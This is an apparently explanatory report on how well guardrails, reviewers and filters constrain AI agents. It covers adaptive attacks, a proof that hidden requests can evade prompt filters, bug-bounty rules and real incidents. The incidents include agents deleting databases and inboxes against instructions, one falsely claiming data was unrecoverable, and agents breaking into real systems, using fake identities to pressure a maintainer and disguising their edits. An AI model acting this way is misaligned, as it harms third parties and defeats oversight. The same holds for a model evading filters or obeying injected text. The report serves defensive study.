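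A strict setting can make a reviewer nearly unusable. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email. The system blocked 18 of them when its classifier checked every type of action. It blocked none in its default setting, which skips the classifier for the types of action it often misjudges and has a language model assess those in context. But zero out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%, or nearly 600 wrongly blocked actions in every 10,000 legitimate ones.

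### Reviewers compared with people and with no reviewer

A 17% miss rate is better than no review at all but compares poorly with review by a careful engineer. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched auto mode, describing the feature as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully checked every action.

Most people don't check permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and would have allowed only six of those the testers refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about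 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake, so engineers on a live system might do better. But Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, which suggests that many approve them without reading. In August 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

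StepGuard shows more clearly what a reviewer adds to an agent, because Zheng and colleagues ran the same agent with and without StepGuard on standard benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test resistance to prompt injection. AgentHarm measures how far the agent complies with harmful tasks, and also includes harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Attack success or harm score, no guard | With StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | With StepGuard |
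|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

StepGuard cut attack success by 77.3% and the completion of legitimate tasks by only 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the two injection benchmarks. It is a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and takes about 0.6 seconds per call. The result was much worse on AgentHarm, where the agent completed a quarter less legitimate work than it would have without StepGuard.

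The training method explains some of this performance. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of agent sessions that were identical up to a risky step, where one took a safe action and the other an unsafe one, so the model couldn't succeed by treating certain tools as suspicious. After the first round of training, the model was too cautious, correctly judging only 69% of safe examples but 91% of unsafe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever kind it was getting wrong more often, and accuracy moved to 78% on safe examples and 86% on unsafe ones. Like moving a threshold, this reduced false alarms but let the model miss more unsafe examples.

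A harder check used 100 hand-labelled recorded sessions from a different source. StepGuard wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe sessions (24%) and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones. It was judging whole sessions after the fact rather than single calls, and half of the safe sessions contained an attack that the agent had resisted. Still, the false alarm rate is much higher than the AgentDojo result might lead a buyer to expect.

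### Attackers who study the filter

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can look at the defence first and tailor an attack to it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test StepGuard against any such adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for most of them. For one of the 12, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and an adaptive attack reached 96%. Zheng and colleagues measured 1.9% for MetaSecAlign when they compared it with StepGuard on AgentDojo. StepGuard's 1.2% on that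 benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had studied it.

Four of the 12 defences were filters that scan for injections. An automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker had an advantage because he received the filter's score as well as its verdict after each attempt. A product might reveal neither, but an attacker who can run a copy of the filter gets both.

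Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful attack messages read like routine workplace text, so filters could catch them only by also blocking much legitimate text. Combining several filters did not fix this. The researchers still consider filters worth having because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Later tests of auto mode came closer to this standard. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the system it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one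 had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That is a much better record than those of the filters Nasr and colleagues broke, and the gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than fix individual flaws. But the comparison relies on attacks that Apollo had already tried on the old version, so it does not show how the new version would fare against someone who had studied it.

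In another test for Anthropic, by a company called Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the reviewer, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, which means the models themselves stopped nearly all the attacks. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the same test, a reviewer lowered the attack success rate against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards, so the second figure may be out of date.

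### What the filtering theorem proves

These results leave open whether a better filter could one day catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, whose authors include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can do so. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter's designers can query the model as they build the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's internal workings when it runs.
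- The filter must let ordinary prompts through. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. The reasoning is that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would itself need checking.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation.

A well-known time-lock puzzle asks for the value of

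r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Whoever chose the primes can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If n has 2,048 binary digits, a few thousand multiplications are then enough, even when t is in the billions.

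The proof uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request from the filter:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, uses the shortcut to find its answer, and encrypts the request with a key derived from that answer. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits.
2. The attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and supplies his digits in place of the random numbers it would use to pick its words. The result is an innocent-looking prompt.
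3. The target model works back from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle by doing all t squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time for t squarings. Without them it can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one, so it can't block such prompts without blocking ordinary ones at practically the same rate.

Step 3 is the weak point for drawing conclusions about current products. The target is a model built to decode hidden requests in this way. The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have been exploited in practice before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million in the Ethereum cryptocurrency through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical.

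A milder form of the problem already occurs. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by disguising requests and answers in ways the model could interpret but the classifiers could not. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive a worse answer, although the difference between the two results suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others.

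Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. But it applies only where the harm in an answer is too hard for any efficient filter to recognise. If the harm is easy to recognise, they note, the filter is trivial to build. A reviewer can see a contract attached to an email to a stranger, so the theorem doesn't rule out catching it. The reviewer's difficulty is knowing whether the user agreed to send the contract, which more computing power won't resolve.

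### How much filters raise the cost of an attack

A filter that someone can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it takes weeks. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block, and train the classifiers on synthetic examples based on it.

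The tests look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers defended against these in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. In production, this generation of classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

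Further testing did break that design. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They compared three systems:

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
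| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail, and each took 27 hours to find on average. The second system had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. These counts are small, and finding only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries could be luck, since the old rate would have produced about four. In the bounty, nobody got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions about as fully as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

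The latest version adds a probe that reads the internal numbers the model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the numbers. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't cover this system, because it concerns filters without access to the model's internals. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

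Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version, and none found a way to get answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier in the table. Unlike StepGuard's benchmark results, the attack results come from people who were trying to beat this particular system and could adapt as they went. The findings support the claim that a filter can make attacks much harder with little disruption to ordinary users.

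The email assistant is harder to protect. A universal jailbreak of the constitutional classifiers has to produce detailed answers to most of a list of questions, but a thief who wants the contract needs only one email to get through. Instructions for making a nerve agent are also dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text. Whether an email with the contract attached is a theft depends on what the user wanted, which the email's text may not show.

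## What developers design and test guardrails to do

Developers designed the first guardrails to block harmful text, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do. These guardrails were for chatbots, where the main worry was a person asking for something dangerous. Blocking a chatbot's answer prevents the harm. With the email assistant, the harm happens when the mail server delivers the contract. Whether it can do so depends on credentials and permissions, which refusal tests don't cover.

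### Tests of what a model will write

Testers usually evaluate a chatbot's guardrails by submitting harmful requests and counting how many the model answers, then submitting harmless ones and counting how many it wrongly refuses. Neither count involves a tool call. Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers this way.

Developers kept this format when their products began to take actions. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse websites and operate a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that got the agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only the model's use in the desktop version of Codex. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It offered no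 reward for getting Codex to take a harmful action such as deleting a database.

Anthropic also pays testers who get dangerous answers from its models. An early programme offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raised the maximum to $35,000 and bases the payment on how detailed and accurate the model's answers to the programme's biology questions are.

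These tests suit their purpose, because no permission system can take back instructions for a biological weapon once someone has read them. But a model could pass all these tests and still forward the contract.

### When a failure counts as a security flaw

Developers run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reports of security flaws. Developers have to specify which failures qualify, and these rules are a useful guide to what a developer is prepared to defend.

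An older version of OpenAI's security bounty excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It also excluded running code inside the model's Python sandbox, which OpenAI called an intended feature. Researchers who believed they had run code outside the sandbox could report it, with evidence. OpenAI was treating the sandbox as the security boundary and did not consider the model's choice of what to run inside it a security matter.

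In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second programme for safety problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular dangers. OpenAI wants flaws that let users exceed their authorised permissions reported to the security programme instead.

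Google's bug bounty rules already excluded harmful answers that anyone could find online (Google, 2023). *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate programme for AI flaws, which Google launched in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. But according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's own examples of qualifying flaws include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Both accounts can be true if Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes and pays for those that harm a victim.

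Microsoft makes that distinction in its severity ratings. An injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "Important". Microsoft handles harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating.

The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content and does not mention prompt injection by name. It accepts reports of ways to bypass the prompt that asks a Claude Code user to approve a command, though Anthropic warned that many such reports would duplicate problems it was already fixing.

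| Developer | A user jailbreaks the model | An outsider injects a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public programmes | A safety issue if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time |
| Google | Outside the reward programme | Qualifies if it changes a victim's account or data, or leaks the data |
| Microsoft | A content issue | A security flaw, rated by its effect on another user |
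| Anthropic | Outside the security programme, with a separate one for universal jailbreaks | No specific rule, but bypassing the command approval prompt qualifies |

These cases all involve harm to someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the person who wrote it. This follows from defining a security boundary as a separation between levels of trust. A stranger who obtains a user's contract has crossed that boundary, unlike a user who persuades his own assistant to give a rude answer.

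OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time shows how differently developers treat models and ordinary software. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though a thief who sent it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the contract if the attempts were independent. A permission check that let the wrong person in one time in ten would plainly be broken. The threshold is reasonable for sorting reports, because OpenAI has to reproduce a problem to study it, but it is not a measure of acceptable risk for customers.

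Bounty rules are weaker evidence of how much a developer cares about a problem. Anthropic's top payment for a universal jailbreak is higher than the $30,000 maximum on Microsoft's standard Copilot scale, even though Anthropic does not class jailbreaks as security flaws. Microsoft pays more for conventional bugs, with up to $30,000 for code injection and up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, the category that includes prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable award, so a prompt injection that exposes a conventional flaw can earn more than $8,000.

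Most of these rules are also written with an attacker in mind. When an overeager agent uploads the contract to an unapproved signing service, there is no attacker, and other people may be unable to reproduce what the agent did. OpenAI's programme could still cover such cases, because it accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if they show plausible and material harm.

### What customers have to enforce themselves

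If a developer does not treat a model's judgement as a security boundary, whoever builds an agent on that model has to supply one. Microsoft advises its Azure customers to give an AI system the least privilege it needs and to keep secrets where neither the system nor its plugins can access them. It also recommends scanning outputs for credentials and using its Prompt Shields filter to identify and "potentially block" prompt injections. The first two measures limit the damage if the filter misses an injection, because the model cannot leak secrets it has no access to.

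OpenAI's advice for cybersecurity work includes filesystem, network and identity boundaries. Microsoft does not regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, so a customer who puts a password in the prompt and instructs the model never to reveal it is relying on secrecy that Microsoft does not promise.

The bounty rules also treat some failures as the customer's responsibility. For an event in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. In its policy, Anthropic similarly holds users responsible for what happens when they turn on a Claude Code mode that accepts all file edits automatically. In that mode, the agent can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then run the changed file. By the same reasoning, a company that gives its email assistant access to every file and lets it send mail without restriction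 shares the blame if a stranger's message causes the assistant to send out the contract.

### Guardrails that change with the deployment

Customers cannot tell from a model's name which guardrails it runs with. Developers turn some guardrails off when testing what a model can do, because refusals reveal little about its ability. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes one such test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the production system prompts, the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, or the reviewer that checks risky tool calls. During the testing, agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

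The experiment omitted the production guardrails by design, so the incident does not show how often they would have failed. It does show that a laboratory needs another way to contain a model whenever it measures the model's full ability. OpenAI also says that research without production safeguards requires strong sandboxing and isolation.

Developers also relax guardrails for approved security users, who may need help that would be dangerous to give to others. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is a version of Fable 5.1 with looser guardrails. A permission system can control which customers get the looser version, but within that version more depends on the model's own judgement.

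Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's control. Filters on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and the new holder can train the model further to weaken its refusals. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as having no guardrails. That description may be too strong, since the article cites no test of what the model refuses, but any refusals it does have remain only if the holder chooses to keep them.

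### The refusals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models available over the internet. This meant submitting real attack commands and the code used to exploit the company's systems, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face attributes this to the guardrails' inability to distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

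The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and used it to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruders had touched. The team says this took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) refers to an unnamed model from one leading American company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies Claude Opus and Fable. The basic account comes from Hugging Face alone, and it omits the wording of the requests and how many were refused. It is good evidence that guardrails obstructed one urgent investigation, but it does not show how often this happens.

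The episode exposes a weakness in the usual measure of wrongful refusals, which averages over all users and so hides failures that affect only one group. A filter may block very little ordinary traffic and still make the system useless to an incident responder, because nearly everything a responder submits looks like an attack. As with the contract, the text alone does not show who is using it or why.

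A provider could get some of that information from outside the text by verifying a security team in advance, then attach a looser setting to its account. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, says that no frontier provider offers incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. If she is right, the looser settings for approved security users are not yet available to a company during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

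Borah (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, that guardrails applied to the people cleaning up after the attacking agents but not to the agents themselves. He concludes that security teams should not depend on controls that someone else operates. This is sound advice about availability, but a company that runs its own model must also supply its own protection against misuse.

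### From harmful answers to harmful actions

Developers now design guardrails for agents as well as chatbots. Since 2025 they have trained and tested models on unauthorised access, destructive actions and prompt injection. Examples include OpenAI's training of Astra and Anthropic's reviewer for auto mode. Newer bounty rules also offer rewards for hijacking agents, alongside the older prizes for eliciting dangerous answers.

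After the July incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and system prompt could cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its rate under the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI also ran its reviewer on some recorded sessions from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

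Those results are serious evidence against the claim that guardrails have no bearing on what agents do, but they show only a relative reduction. If the original rate were 50%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.5%, or between four and five compromises in one pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The reviewer also judged past actions by agents that had not been working under it. If it had blocked their first attempts, they might have stopped or looked for actions it would allow.

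None of the three companies claims in these documents that its guardrails alone will contain an agent. OpenAI comes closest when it says its production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe, though this is a claim about detection, which is narrower than containment. In the same report, OpenAI warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". That warning also covers enforced controls such as OpenAI's own sandbox, which had just failed. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and Microsoft says only that its filter may block an injection.

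## Incidents in which agents had real access

In 2025 and 2026, agents with access to real systems leaked data, deleted records and broke into organisations unrelated to their tasks. These incidents are evidence about guardrails only if we know what instructions each agent had, which guardrails were on, what the agent could access and what ended the incident.

### Text from an outsider

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant, answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak information from those sources by sending an employee an email. The leak could happen when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with other material, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Labs named the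 flaw EchoLeak and described it publicly in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

Copilot was running with its normal guardrails, including a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers' email got past the filter. The researchers also got around an enforced control, a fixed rule that limited which addresses the employee's browser would contact. If that rule had held, Copilot might still have followed the email's instructions, but the data could not have left by that route.

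EchoLeak was a demonstration, but in February 2026 an attack connected with prompt injection reached thousands of real machines. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used a second agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands on Cline's build system. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that text in a report could take over the agent and open a path to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline fixed the flaw when Khan made it public, but one of the credentials still worked. About a week later, someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

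According to Khan, someone found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. If so, the model's own training was the only guardrail against it. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, but it does not need to run commands on a system connected to the release process. Without that access, a hijacked agent could have done little more than mislabel bugs.

### Acting against an instruction

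In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records with the platform's rollback feature.

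Lemkin's instruction was clear and he had repeated it, but the agent had write access to the live data, so the freeze worked only if the model followed it every time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent confined to the development database cannot change live records even if it ignores a freeze.

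Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a similar failure with email, one of a collection of incidents from ordinary use. A system deleted and archived large volumes of email, then admitted that this violated explicit instructions. The description matches an episode that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had posted about in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting them. She messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but this had no effect, so she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

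Yue thought her inbox was so large that the harness had summarized the conversation to make room, and that the summary had left out her instruction. If she was right, better training in following instructions would not have helped much, because the model no longer had the instruction. A mailbox permission, unlike a rule in a prompt, stays in force even if the harness drops text from the conversation.

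In another incident in the same collection, a system told not to change some code created a second process to change it. A sandbox like Claude Code's would have restricted both processes, but the instruction applied only to the first.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tasked agents with breaking in and retrieving a hidden piece of data, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. These actions involved real people and organisations, unlike those in the Astra simulation.

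In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions caused real harm.

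AISI had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. The models still had their safety training. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents were to attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet or instructed them not to deceive people. AISI explains that it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. It was therefore relying on safety training to limit what the agents did online.

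The prompt also contained a mistake that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but says this doesn't fully explain the incident, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44. These rates do not measure each model's restraint alone, because what an agent did in one run depended partly on what earlier agents had left behind. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts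 it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

That is also a case of outside text influencing an agent, though an unusual one, because the messages helped the later agents with the task they already had. A filter that checks for text contradicting the user's request might not have flagged them.

The attack ended because AISI's general security monitoring flagged an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems but left the open internet within reach.

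### One contractor, four companies

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests AI models for several developers. In 2026 some of its test environments had live internet access that neither Irregular nor its customers knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when Claude models were tested in them. The models had capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a machine and finding a hidden piece of information. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that come with its products, but the models had their ordinary safety training.

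In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

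Mythos 5 reached real systems in a different way, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. A document in its exercise told employees of a made-up company to install a package that did not exist, so the model used that package's name. To register a PyPI account, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to get further into the company's infrastructure.

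Early in that run, Mythos 5 had written that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for its secure connections and the date on the systems was in 2026. The safety training had given it the right rule, but it misjudged whether the rule applied, a mistake the prompt had encouraged.

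The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It then found that the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also broke into real systems while Irregular was testing them. OpenAI's model had likewise been told that it had no internet access, and it also attacked a real site that shared its name with a fictional target. The Google incidents took place in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini was asked to get information from a simulated organisation, which again shared its name with a real company. In one run, it guessed passwords until it got in. In two others, it found and used login details that other companies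 had exposed in public repositories.

Google says that Gemini stopped in all three runs once it detected that it was inside real services. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google therefore did not count the incidents as misalignment, and that it did not at first think they needed public disclosure because they had done no harm. Stopping probably limited the damage, but it can't prevent unauthorised access if the model has to enter a system before it can detect that the system is off limits.

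### A search for a statistic

Unlike the agents in those tests, which had orders to attack something, the agent that entered an Australian government system in June 2026 was doing research. OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, a question its models are supposed to answer from published statistics. The agent was an experimental internal model that OpenAI was training and evaluating without the full safeguards of its public products.

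The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. In a later statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. The company said it found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

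Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the system's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no", and that the agent found a way around them. This is a clear example of the overeager failure, since the agent's task did not call for breaking in.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it by mid-August while reviewing old training runs, a review it began after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, whose staff saw the message the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

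### The cases side by side

| Case | The agent's instructions | Guardrails | Access | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Answer an employee's question | Normal product guardrails, including an injection filter | The employee's mail, files and chats | Aim Labs reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it |
| Cline, February 2026 | Sort bug reports | Safety training | Commands on the build system | Cline withdrew the altered release after about eight hours |
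| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | Safety training | The live database | The deletion ran to completion; a rollback restored the data |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | Safety training | Deleting and archiving mail | The user shut the program down |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack a simulated network; nothing on how to use the internet | Safety training on, cyber classifiers off | Open internet, on purpose | A traffic alert, after which staff stopped all runs |
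| Claude Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Find the flag; the prompt denied internet access | Safety training on, classifiers and monitoring off | Open internet, by mistake | The model did not stop because the target was real; Anthropic found the runs in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Irregular | As above | As above | As above | PyPI removed the package |
| Internal Claude model at Irregular | As above | As above | As above | The model stopped after breaking in |
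| Gemini at Irregular, May 2026 | Get information from a fictional company | Not reported | Open internet, by mistake | The model stopped after breaking in, according to Google |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Find a spending figure | Reduced safeguards | Live web | Nobody intervened; OpenAI found the breach in August |

Only Gemini and the internal Claude model stopped because they recognised that a target was real, and both had already entered it. A list of incidents includes only cases in which every safeguard in the way failed or was missing, so it can't show how often guardrails or other safeguards succeed. If a guardrail stops an agent at the first step, or a permission check refuses its command, there is no incident to report.

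### How much the incidents can prove

Calculating a rate also requires the number of uneventful runs, and two of the disclosures include something close to that. AISI had 10 bad runs in 122, or 8%. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which it broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second.

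The gap does not show that AISI's agents behaved 2,000 times worse, because the test conditions differed and some agents in both groups ran the same model. AISI's agents all had an open internet connection and a very hard task. Anthropic's count covers many kinds of evaluation, most of them in environments meant to be closed, and Anthropic does not say how many actually had a path to the internet. If only a few hundred did, the rate among those would be around 1 or 2%. Neither figure can be applied to a company's email assistant, which has a different task and different access.

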